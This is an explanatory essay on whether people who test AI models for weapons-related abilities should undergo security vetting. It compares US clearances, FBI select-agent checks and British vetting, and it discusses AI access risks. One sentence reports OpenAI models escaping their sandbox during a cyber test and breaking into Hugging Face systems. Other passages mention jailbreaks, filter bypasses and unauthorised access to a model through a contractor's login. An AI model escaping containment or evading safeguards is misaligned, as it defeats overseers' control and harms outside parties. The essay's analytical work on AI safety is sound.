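# Should people who test AI models for weapons-related abilities need security vetting?

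## What do evaluators of weapons-related abilities handle, and who could misuse it?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help someone cause large-scale harm. The tests mostly cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. AI companies run these tests before releasing a new model, and sometimes after, and use the results to decide whether to release it and what protections to add. An evaluator is a person or organisation, inside or outside the company, that does the testing.

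Evaluators try to get a model to give help that nobody wants the public to have, and those who succeed then have it themselves. This raises the question of vetting, meaning any check on a person before they get access. Vetting can be as light as proof of identity or as strict as a security clearance, which is a government's decision that a person may see classified information up to a stated level. The FBI check that American laboratory staff must pass before handling certain dangerous pathogens falls between the two. Whether evaluators need any of these checks depends on what they handle.

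### Who does the testing

Company staff do most of this testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives its members three reasons to bring in outsiders as well, which are to confirm that the company's own tests were sound, to try other methods on the same model, and to get expertise the company lacks. For that expertise, companies hire people such as biosecurity specialists and professional hackers. Private evaluators have also emerged to meet the demand for outside testing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names METR, which measures how much substantial work a model can do by itself, and Irregular, which concentrates on cybersecurity. Governments also test models, and the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025.

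Trial participants, who are easy to overlook, also handle the models being tested. To measure uplift, the extra success people have at a harmful task (or a safe stand-in for it) when a model helps them, researchers need ordinary people to try the task with and without the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a working laboratory and gave half of them models whose safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers, were off. Few people would call these novices evaluators, but half of them had access to the models, so anyone who argues for vetting evaluators has to address trial participants too.

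Developers sometimes give evaluators a safeguards-removed model, which lacks some or all of the public version's refusals and filters. The public version refuses many dangerous requests. When it does, testers learn how well the refusals work but very little about the underlying ability, which a determined user might still reach by some trick.

### A biology test and a cyber test

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of an uplift test. Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights tested an unreleased model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

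One study's staff wanted lay participants, reasoning that an expert could already do harm without the model. They invited more than 7,000 people through professors, mailing lists and social media. Over 2,000 registered, and staff checked each person's schooling by hand. Participants in the biology arm needed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but could not have finished a degree in one.

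About 140 people took part in the biology arm. Each played a fictional attacker and had to write that attacker's plan in the first person, stage by stage. The organisers sent out a finished sample plan beforehand to show how much detail they wanted. One group then worked for six hours with an ordinary search engine. Another had the model, under an invented name so that nobody could tell whose it was. The rest planned without the model, then returned another day and spent four hours improving their plans with it.

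Biologists and specialists in terrorist operations scored each plan between four and six times without knowing which plans the model had helped with. The researchers called uplift material only if the model raised some score by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions. Only the radiological plans met this standard, although the experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology cases. Amazon then trained the model against that weakness, updated its content filter and repeated the test, and the model stayed under the thresholds.

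A cyber test needs far fewer people. One common form is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers build a computer system with a deliberate flaw, hide a piece of text behind it, and see whether the model can get to the text. The model works as an agent, issuing commands and reacting to the results. It runs inside a sandbox, an environment that its builders have cut off from the internet and their own systems. OpenAI runs its internal cyber tests in a sandbox with certain safeguards disabled, to measure what the model can do.

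The testers log and score each run. They repeat runs, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and compare the results with the level at which the company's safety policy calls for more protection. Someone must still judge what a good score means, and the Frontier Model Forum wants outside reviewers to ask whether such exercises measure real attacking ability or only skill at solving puzzles.

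### What the tests leave behind

Five sorts of material go into these tests or come out of them that could do harm in the wrong hands.

| Material | In the biology test | In the cyber test | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and reference answers | Scenarios, scoring guide, sample plan | Flawed systems and their solutions | A reader gets a worked lesson; a developer could train a model on the answers and spoil the test |
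| The model's outputs | Plans and the conversations behind them | Logs of each run, including any attack that worked | A reader gets help that the public model would refuse |
| The record of what the model can and cannot do | Which weapons and which stages it helped with | Which tasks it solved, and how often | An attacker learns which model to use, and for what |
| The safeguards-removed model | The unreleased model, before the later fixes | The model with safeguards disabled | Whoever reaches it can ask it new questions |
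| Login credentials | Accounts on the testing platform | Accounts and keys for the test environment | The holder may reach everything above |

The questions, the outputs and the record are information hazards, which means true information whose spread could help someone do harm. Some are more hazardous than others. Most of what a lay participant writes in six hours is presumably poor, and a thief would have trouble telling the good parts from the bad without expert scores. The four arms of the Amazon study produced 27,766 prompts and responses in 6,829 conversations, and this material is sensitive less because of its size than because the resulting plans were scored.

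A record of a model's abilities can also become outdated. Gupta and colleagues could fairly comfortably publish their finding that their model had helped most with radiological plans, because Amazon had by then fixed the model and retested it. The same finding would have been more useful to an attacker if it had leaked between the first test and the fix.

Unlike a stolen document, a model with its safeguards removed can answer a thief's own questions. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in which a malicious evaluator planning a cyberattack could ask such a model for help. They also warn about less obvious leaks, such as transcripts that contain hazardous details about pathogens, or notes on which tricks get past a filter. On the whole, they think companies can manage these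 risks with technical, legal and physical safeguards, and that more rigorous evaluations are worth the risk.

### How deep the access goes

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. To give companies and evaluators a shared vocabulary, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), or black-box access, the evaluator can question the model and read its answers and the text of its reasoning, but cannot inspect its internal workings. The developer provides basic information and at least 20 business days of access. At AL2, or grey-box access, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model (train it further on the evaluator's own data), change how it selects words, and see the probabilities behind each one. At AL3, or white-box access, the evaluator can inspect and alter the model's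 internal workings and the filters around it, and receives a detailed breakdown of the training data. Access in practice falls well short of this. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

Even the shallowest level of this scheme, AL1, includes the model with its safeguards removed and the power to turn the filters off. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, so they plainly don't mean to reserve it for a few trusted evaluators. The levels track how much an evaluator can learn about how the model works, which is what a competitor would like to steal. Somebody who wants help with a weapon has less use for the model's internal numbers. Deeper access adds some risk of weapons misuse, since fine-tuning can bring out harmful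 abilities that plain questioning misses, but the largest increase in that risk comes at AL1.

Hurel and colleagues take over the same three levels in a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. RUSI's taskforce consulted 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops at the end of 2025, with support from Google. It looked only at closed models, whose inner workings the developer keeps to itself, and only at evaluators outside government. The report sorts the dangers of access into seven categories:

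- model theft, in which someone copies the model;
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about how the developer made the model to build a similar one;
- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden behaviour;
- jailbreak or safety bypass, which means tricking the model past its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- credential compromise, when an adversary gets hold of an evaluator's login;
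- access persistence, when the login still works after the job is over.

Weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, is separate in that any of these might lead to it. The taskforce then rated the types of access against the dangers. A dash marks a pairing it left unrated.

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
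|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Med | Low | – | High | Med | Low | Med | Med |
| Reading the internals | High | Med | – | Med | Med | High | Med | – |
| Changing the internals | Med | – | High | High | High | Med | Med | High |
| Settings | – | – | Low | Med | – | Med | Med | Med |
| Training data | – | High | Med | Low | Med | High | Med | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Med | Low | Med | Low | High | Med | – |
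| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Med | – | – | – | High |
| Computing hardware | Med | Low | Med | Low | Med | Med | High | High |

"High" means the attack would be significantly harder without this access, "medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" means it contributes only slightly or indirectly. These ratings are expert judgements informed by research and reported incidents, not measurements, and Hurel and colleagues call them "indicative rather than conclusive". The evidence is limited because companies disclose few incidents, and most of the report's examples come from outside third-party evaluation.

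Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals carries the highest risk, and that questions and answers, and evaluation results, carry the lowest. That seems sensible for evaluations in general, but it looks wrong, or at least incomplete, for weapons tests. The matrix has no separate row for questions put to a safeguards-removed model, and the report's summary of AL1 leaves that model out, although Charnock and colleagues put it there. The ratings also don't distinguish results on office tasks from results on pathogens. An evaluator with only a chat window and a set of scores would therefore be rated a modest risk, even though in a CBRN test those may be the two things most worth stealing.

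### Four people to worry about

Vetting checks individuals, so it matters who is being checked. Hurel and colleagues distinguish deliberate exploitation from unintentional compromise, and they include security screening of personnel among their remedies. Four cases are worth separating, because a check that catches one may be useless against another.

A malicious insider has authorized access and intends harm, perhaps from the day they applied for the job. A background check might reveal warning signs if the person's past contains any.

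Some insiders start out honest and are recruited later, when a foreign state, a criminal group or a competitor offers them money or pressures them. RUSI's examples include a former Google employee whom the US Justice Department indicted for economic espionage, alleging that he stole AI secrets for Chinese companies. He worked for a developer, but the route would be the same for an outside evaluator. Vetting at hiring cannot detect an offer made years later.

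The careless insider wants no harm done and leaves a folder open, or shares a password. Carelessness seldom appears in a police record.

An impostor is an outsider who poses as an evaluator to get access to the model. Open recruitment is the most obvious way in. When a study recruits participants through mailing lists and social media and screens them for coursework, a person with bad intentions can qualify with one biology course. Someone who steals an evaluator's password gets much the same access.

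In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a limited number of companies for testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. They reportedly used the login of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's (2026) account of the story. Fortune (2026) also attributed the access partly to the contractor's membership in the group. Bloomberg's source said the group had kept using the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor and said it had no indication that the activity had spread further.

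If that account is right, the contractor had a real job and a real login. Nothing in the reports suggests that a foreign intelligence service was involved. The contractor seems to have been somewhere between careless and disloyal, with friends who wanted to try the model. It is hard to say whether a background check would have turned up a warning.

Some harms don't come from untrustworthy testers, so vetting would not prevent them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment during a cyber test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

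Other material is hardly secret. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, despite the safeguards. An evaluator who leaks an answer adds little if a publicly available model will already give it.

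The case for vetting has to rest on what evaluators can access and the public cannot: the model with its safeguards removed, the unpublished results, and the answer key. Even then, someone who steals an evaluator's password gets the same access however trustworthy the evaluator is. For each item, one can ask whether the harm would still have happened with a more trustworthy evaluator.

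## How do security clearances and select-agent checks work?

The United States already vets people for access to dangerous information and materials in two ways, through security clearances and through a much lighter FBI check on laboratory staff. A rule for AI evaluators would probably copy one of them. The FBI check covers work with select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer the government regulates. Britain also has a graded system. Officials use the heavier checks to find out different things from the lighter ones, so strictness alone isn't enough to choose between them.

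### Getting an American clearance

People cannot apply for a security clearance themselves. A federal agency, or a contractor that already holds a clearance as a company, has to sponsor them for a job that requires access to classified information. The intelligence agencies start the process only after making a conditional job offer, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*.

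Someone who tests an unclassified model for a private company, using unclassified questions, will see no classified information and so has no sponsor for a clearance. A biosecurity consultant can't get a clearance as general proof of good character to show to each new client. Before the government could require clearances for all evaluators, it would have to classify some of their work or agree to sponsor people who do no classified work.

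The sponsor asks for the level that the job needs. A presidential order defines three levels by the harm a leak could be expected to do: damage to national security (Confidential), serious damage (Secret) and exceptionally grave damage (Top Secret). Some intelligence requires approval beyond a clearance. The Department of Energy has two clearances of its own, L and Q, because it guards Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, which is classified from the moment it exists. A Q clearance requires the same kind of investigation as a Top Secret clearance and covers Restricted Data at every level. An L clearance requires the investigation for a Secret clearance and covers Restricted Data only up to Confidential.

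The applicant then fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages. It covers ten years of homes, jobs and schools, with the names of people who can confirm them. It also covers relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some mental health history. Lying on it is a crime. The government is slowly bringing in a simpler replacement, and collected just over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of reforming the system.

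An investigator then checks the applicant's answers. GAO, Congress's audit office, estimates in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95% of the federal government's background investigations. For a Secret clearance, investigators mostly check records, such as FBI files, police reports and credit history, and interview the applicant only if they find a possible problem. For Top Secret, they always interview the applicant and also talk to neighbours, colleagues and references. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph or a psychological examination.

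An adjudicator, not the investigator, decides the case by reviewing the file against 13 guidelines. The Director of National Intelligence issued the current version in December 2016, and it took effect the following June. The guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct (chiefly dishonesty), finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology.

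Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can ease it. Large unpaid debts count against an applicant, for example, but less so if they came from a divorce or an illness and the person is now paying them off. Adjudicators are supposed to weigh the whole person, including how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the applicant was, and whether it is likely to happen again. If doubt remains, they must refuse the clearance. Most cases depend on judgement, but Congress has added a few absolute bans, such as one on clearing current unlawful users of controlled drugs.

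The intelligence agencies tell applicants that they look for loyalty to the United States, honesty, reliability and discretion, and for freedom from blackmail risk and from "conflicting allegiances to other countries". An adjudicator predicts from a person's past behavior how they will behave for years, perhaps under pressure.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency makes 85% of the government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). If a contractor's applicant is likely to be denied, they receive a written statement of the reasons. They can reply and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and the losing side can appeal to a board. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges since then have mostly declined to review the merits of clearance decisions.

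A favourable decision only makes a person eligible for access to classified information. To see any of it, they must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their task requires that particular information. The agreement binds them for life unless the government releases them, and if they breach it they can lose their clearance, their job and any money they made from the disclosure, and can go to prison.

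The government used to reinvestigate Top Secret holders about every five years. It now uses continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records run all the time and send an alert when something changes. DCSA stopped selling the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. People still have to look into the alerts, and the backlog of cases needing an investigator's follow-up grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Contractors complain that DCSA gives them no reliable timetable for closing these cases, and some of the people involved keep working in trusted posts in the meantime.

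### Waiting times, prices and numbers

The table gives DCSA's prices from 1 October 2026 and its most recent figures for contractors' staff, who are the closest equivalent to a private evaluator's employees.

| | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| **Total** | **197 days** | **243 days** |
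| Price of the investigation | $455 | $5,890 |
| Price with the decision included (defence staff) | $735 | $6,240 |

The times come from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, which reported on DCSA's presentation to a committee of officials and contractors. They are averages over all cases. Until 2026 the government usually published averages for the fastest 90%, so part of the apparent slowdown between the old and new figures comes from the change in method. GAO also examined the timeliness data of seven agencies, found 86% of the data inaccurate, and concluded that much of what the government told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated the wait.

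The trend is hard to determine for the same reason. GAO found that first-time Top Secret cases took increasingly long from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. The Performance Accountability Council reports an improvement since then. In the first three months of 2026, the fastest 90% of cases across government took 148 days at the higher level, against the Council's target of 75, and 85 days at the lower level, against its target of 40. Intelligence agencies tell recruits to expect nine to twelve months.

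About 80% of people start work before then, after a preliminary determination in which the agency accepts some risk based on the form, fingerprints and a few quick record checks while the full investigation continues. In the spring of 2026, these determinations took an average of 11 days at the moderate level and 24 at the high level, though the figures rely on agencies' own uneven reporting. Starting work doesn't guarantee access to classified material, and a newcomer may have to do unclassified tasks until the full decision arrives.

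Vetting delays are a particular problem for outside evaluators, who may get less than a week with a model before its release. A firm could meet such a deadline by clearing a standing team in advance, but it could not get a new specialist, such as an expert in plant toxins, cleared in that time.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than delay. The government charges its own agencies the prices above for investigations, plus $990 if an investigator has to check facts abroad (DCSA, 2025). Continuous vetting costs between $83 and $95 a year for each person. Investigating the 140 or so lay participants in the biology arm of Amazon's uplift study would cost about $64,000 at Secret level and about $825,000 at Top Secret. Waiting six months or more would hurt the study far more than the $64,000 bill, and by then the company would probably have released the model.

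About 5.5 million people were eligible for access to classified information early in fiscal year 2026, up from 4.6 million in 2021, according to Department of War (formerly Department of Defense) figures reported by ClearanceJobs. That count leaves out four intelligence agencies, and it includes many people who aren't using their eligibility and some who have left their jobs. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported a government-wide count of just over 4 million at the end of fiscal year 2016, down from 5.1 million three years before. The two series don't match exactly, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable measure of how much the total has grown. Because the system already handles millions of people, a few thousand evaluators would add very little to its workload.

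### Clearing the organisation

A company or university whose staff do classified work needs a facility clearance as well. Like a person, it can't apply on its own, so an agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it for a particular piece of work. It must be established under American law. Its most senior manager, its security officer and the official who runs its insider-threat programme all need personal clearances. It must sign an agreement that lets the government inspect it. To keep classified material on its premises, it also needs approved storage, and approved computers for anything digital.

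DCSA also asks who owns the organisation, who lends it money and who sits on its board. If it finds foreign ownership, control or influence, it can refuse clearance or require remedies, such as a board that keeps the foreign owner away from classified work. This could be a problem for a young evaluation company with overseas investors. DCSA says its current target is to vet a company and its foreign ties within 14 days of receiving a complete package in 90% of cases. That excludes the time the company needs to find a sponsor and put the package together.

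DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to k4i's *GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program*, a summary of an audit. GAO found that DCSA carried out over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and recorded over 800 violations. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the violations were, but every violation happened at an organisation that had passed all these checks.

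For evaluators, the facility clearance may be a heavier burden than personal clearances. A professor who advises on an agency's project can get a personal clearance and read classified material in the agency's building. An evaluator that wants to run classified tests on its own computers must also meet all the requirements for a facility clearance.

### The citizenship rule and its exception

A 1995 executive order generally limits security clearances to American citizens, so permanent residents are normally ineligible however long they have lived in the country. Citizens who also hold another nationality can apply, and the adjudicator weighs the foreign tie under the guidelines.

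Foreigners can get access to classified information only through a Limited Access Authorization, which an agency can grant to someone with special expertise when it has compelling reasons connected with its mission. The authorization covers one specified project and goes no higher than Secret. The holder may see only information that the United States would be willing to release to their own country, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. For contractors, the rules also exclude several categories of information, including Restricted Data, communications security material and intelligence information.

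It isn't a clearance, and the holder can't take it to another job. The decision depends more on diplomacy than on the applicant, because the test is what the applicant's government is allowed to know. Two equally honest chemists, one from a close ally and one from a rival power, will get different answers.

### Vetting for select agents

People who handle dangerous pathogens go through a quite different process, created in its present form by the Bioterrorism Act of 2002. Under its central rule, described in the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005), a laboratory may not give anyone access to the listed agents until the government has approved that person.

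Any university, company or public body that wants to possess a select agent must first register with the Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the health and agriculture departments. The applicant names a responsible official and sets out its agents, rooms, security plans and the purposes of the work, and inspectors visit before approval. Organisations must renew their registration at least every three years. At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered organisations, 36% of them academic, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2025). It approved seven new ones that year, one of which had been waiting since 2019.

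Each person who will have access then needs a security risk assessment. The applicant sends the FBI a form with a photograph and two fingerprint cards. The bureau's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group checks records electronically but does not interview neighbours. If the check turns up nothing, the programme approves the person for three years.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, a 2012 Q&A, counted the ability to gain possession of an agent as access, so staff who could open the freezer needed approval even if the laboratory only stored samples. An equivalent rule for AI testing would cover anyone who can log in to a model with its safeguards removed, including system administrators who never query it.

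The FBI compares applicants with a list of "restricted persons" in federal criminal law. It contains:

- people under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison;
- people with a conviction for such a crime;
- fugitives from justice;
- unlawful users of controlled drugs;
- foreigners who are in the country unlawfully;
- people whom a court or similar body has declared mentally incompetent or committed to an institution;
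- nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents, and anyone who acts for such a government;
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces;
- members of terrorist organisations and people who act for them.

Another provision of the U.S. Code covers people whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorist crimes, of knowing involvement with certain violent organisations, or of being agents of a foreign power. This is the only part of the assessment where suspicion can be grounds for refusing access, as a record can. Unlike the list above, the provision gives the government some choice about whether to limit or refuse access.

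Very few applicants fail. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and 8,902 people had current approval at the end of the year. It refused 18 people that year as restricted persons. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment, and one fell under the mental health provision. Four appealed and all lost. The number of refusals was between 10 and 30 in every year from 2015 to 2023.

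One refusal for every 230 or so approvals could mean that the check does little, or that people who know they would fail don't apply. We can't tell which from these figures. None of the 18 people refused was on the list for terrorism or for acting on behalf of a foreign government.

### Extra scrutiny for the worst agents

Tier 1 is the government's category for the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Of the 230 registered organisations, 119 had registered for at least one Tier 1 agent. The extra rules for Tier 1 date from 2012, four years after the FBI concluded that an Army scientist with approved access to anthrax had sent the letters that killed five people in 2001.

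Before anyone gets access to a Tier 1 agent, their employer must assess their suitability, meaning whether they are trustworthy, stable and reliable enough for the work. The employer must keep assessing them for as long as they have access. It must also give staff a way to report their own or a colleague's problems that might affect safety or security, train them to use it, and act on the reports.

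The regulation lists these procedures but sets no standard for passing them. Federal guidance suggests steps such as confirming qualifications, calling references and interviewing the applicant. Each organisation writes its own plan, which inspectors then review. A careful university may run something close to a small clearance process with its own security and human resources staff, while another may do little more than the paperwork. No independent adjudicator compares decisions across universities.

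### The British levels

In Britain, as in America, an employer or government department must sponsor the applicant. A central office, United Kingdom Security Vetting, handles the national security clearance levels. Below these is the baseline personnel security standard, a check that employers do themselves and that is not formally a clearance.

| Level | What it is for | What the checks add | Usual UK residence |
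|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard | Ordinary government work | Identity, right to work, about three years of job history, unspent convictions | No fixed period |
| Counter-terrorist check | Work near public figures, at sensitive sites, or with material useful to terrorists | Questionnaire, criminal records, MI5 records | 3 years |
| Security check | Regular access to Secret material, occasional supervised access to Top Secret | Credit and financial history | 5 years |
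| Developed vetting | Regular unsupervised access to Top Secret material | Long interview, detailed finances, enquiries with referees and supervisors | 10 years |

In the British system, residence serves much of the purpose that citizenship serves in the American one. Vetting officers need to check an applicant's records, which is difficult if the applicant lived in another country until last year. The residence periods are expectations, and a shorter stay doesn't automatically rule someone out if the officers can find out enough by other means. Applicants don't generally have to be British, though departments reserve some posts for British citizens.

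The counter-terrorist check has no close equivalent among American clearances. It is meant for people who might come near something a terrorist wants, whether or not it is a state secret. In principle, this fits an evaluator's position better than any clearance for reading documents does.

### A French virologist in three systems

Suppose a French virologist with a work visa studies Ebola at an American university. She has never broken the law, and her colleagues think highly of her. Her position would be rare because Ebola research requires a maximum-containment laboratory, and only two academic institutions in the select-agent programme had approval for one in 2024.

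To work with the virus, she sends her form and fingerprints to the FBI. She passes the check because her French nationality doesn't make her a restricted person and she is in the country lawfully. An equally blameless colleague from Iran on the same kind of visa would fail, because Iran is on the State Department's list. The university then assesses her suitability by calling her previous laboratory in Lyon and interviewing her, and enrols her in its reporting scheme. Once the programme approves her, she can handle live Ebola virus.

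Next, a federal agency writes classified questions to test whether AI models can help someone misuse Ebola, and it would like her to grade the answers. She can't get an ordinary clearance because she isn't a U.S. citizen. The agency could request a Limited Access Authorization if it can show a compelling need for her in particular, if the questions are of a kind the United States would share with France, and if investigators can check the past ten years of her life, most of which she spent abroad. Given these requirements, the agency might reasonably look for an American instead. If her university wanted to host the work on its own computers, it would also need a facility clearance.

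She could become a citizen, which for most people requires five years as a permanent resident. An adjudicator deciding on her clearance would then consider her French passport, her parents in France and any contact she has kept with French government laboratories. She would have a fair chance because France is a friendly country, but her family would be considered, which it was not when she applied to work with the virus.

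If a British government body wanted her instead, she could meet the baseline standard as soon as she had a visa and an employer. Her sponsor would have to explain why she hasn't lived in Britain for the three years normally needed for a counter-terrorist check, or the five for a security check. Officers might accept records from France and the United States, or might tell the sponsor to apply again later. In theory, she could get clearance without becoming a British citizen.

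An American colleague of hers with gambling debts, a grudge against the university and a habit of taking samples home without signing for them would pass the FBI's check as easily as she does, as long as he had no serious conviction and wasn't on the list for any other reason. An adjudicator for a clearance would consider the debts under one guideline and the missing signatures under another, and would probably learn of the grudge from an interview with a neighbour. He might well be refused a clearance. The FBI's check is working as designed when it passes him, since it was built to keep out people in certain categories and he belongs to none of them.

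Neither American check was designed for the work of AI evaluators. Much of the clearance process assesses whether a person might favour another country, which is a sensible concern when protecting war plans. But a Frenchwoman's attachment to France is very weak evidence of whether she would help someone start an epidemic. Her finances, honesty and record with confidential material are better evidence, but the select-agent check leaves most of these for her employer to examine. The Tier 1 suitability assessment fits best because it assesses reliability and has no citizenship rule, but its value depends on how thoroughly the university investigates.

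## For which tests does the law already require vetted people?

American law restricts who may see certain information and who may handle certain materials, and evaluators who need either for a test must meet the same conditions as anyone else. It has no general rule about who may test an AI model for weapons-related abilities.

Most information is unclassified by default. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons. Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. They also can't classify basic scientific research with no clear connection to national security. If a private biologist discovers something alarming using her own money, her findings aren't classified, and she doesn't need a clearance to work with them.

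### Nuclear weapons

Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of such material to generate energy. Information on these subjects is secret unless officials have released it. Under the U.S. Code, officials can remove information from the category and put some of it back.

Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the rule applies even to someone who works it out alone from public sources. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976. The government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute. In 2001 the Department of Energy also classified information about a laser method of enriching uranium that Silex Systems, an Australian company, had developed.

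*Security Classification of Information*, a history of these controls, traces scientists' acceptance of them to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Many leading academics had worked on it in secret, so peacetime controls seemed less strange to them than they would have before the war.

Anyone who communicates, receives or tampers with Restricted Data commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe the data will be used to injure it. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens, as the government did in 1979.

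The magazine *The Progressive* was about to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and pieced the answer together. In *United States v. Progressive*, the government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the article was dangerous because it explained concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. Judge Robert Warren, with some reluctance, granted a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

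That September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. No appeals court ever decided whether the government may suppress nuclear information that a private person has worked out, so the doctrine rests on one district judge's preliminary ruling.

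### Can a model's answer be Restricted Data?

A language model that explains how a bomb works does roughly what Morland did, combining scattered public facts into something more useful. Zhang and Henderson think such an answer may well communicate Restricted Data, and that the developer would probably be liable even if every fact in it was public. They add that a company's own warnings about nuclear risk could help a prosecutor show that the company had reason to expect harm.

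They also distinguish between models with published and private weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. If a company publishes the weights and users can extract nuclear secrets from them, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data. If the company keeps the weights private and filters the model's answers, perhaps only the answers would be.

This argument seems right about secrecy, because the legal definition doesn't depend on who or what produced the information. Its claim about liability is weaker, because *Progressive* was a civil case about one known article, and a prosecutor would have to prove what people at the company intended or had reason to believe. A developer that blocks nuclear questions and reports its failures to the government would be a poor target for prosecution.

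An uncleared evaluator who gets a convincing nuclear bomb design out of a model may have Restricted Data on her laptop if the design is correct, and she could be breaking the law if she shares it carelessly. She can't easily tell whether it is correct, and a retired weapons designer who could tell her has signed an agreement not to.

### Why the government ran Anthropic's nuclear tests

Anthropic said it didn't assess the risk alone because nuclear weapons information is sensitive. It went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. NNSA specialists began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic brought its model into a top secret environment because the NNSA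 could not share its secrets with the company. Anthropic believed this was a first for a frontier model. It didn't disclose what the specialists found.

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA staff wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive, and the team used it to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations.

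The NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. In real use, it did raise some false alarms when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. Uncleared engineers built the classifier, but only after cleared specialists had decided what information the engineers could have.

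A company can still test a model for nuclear weapons-related abilities by itself, as Amazon did in its uplift study. But without classified knowledge to score against, such a test mostly measures how well the model teaches public science.

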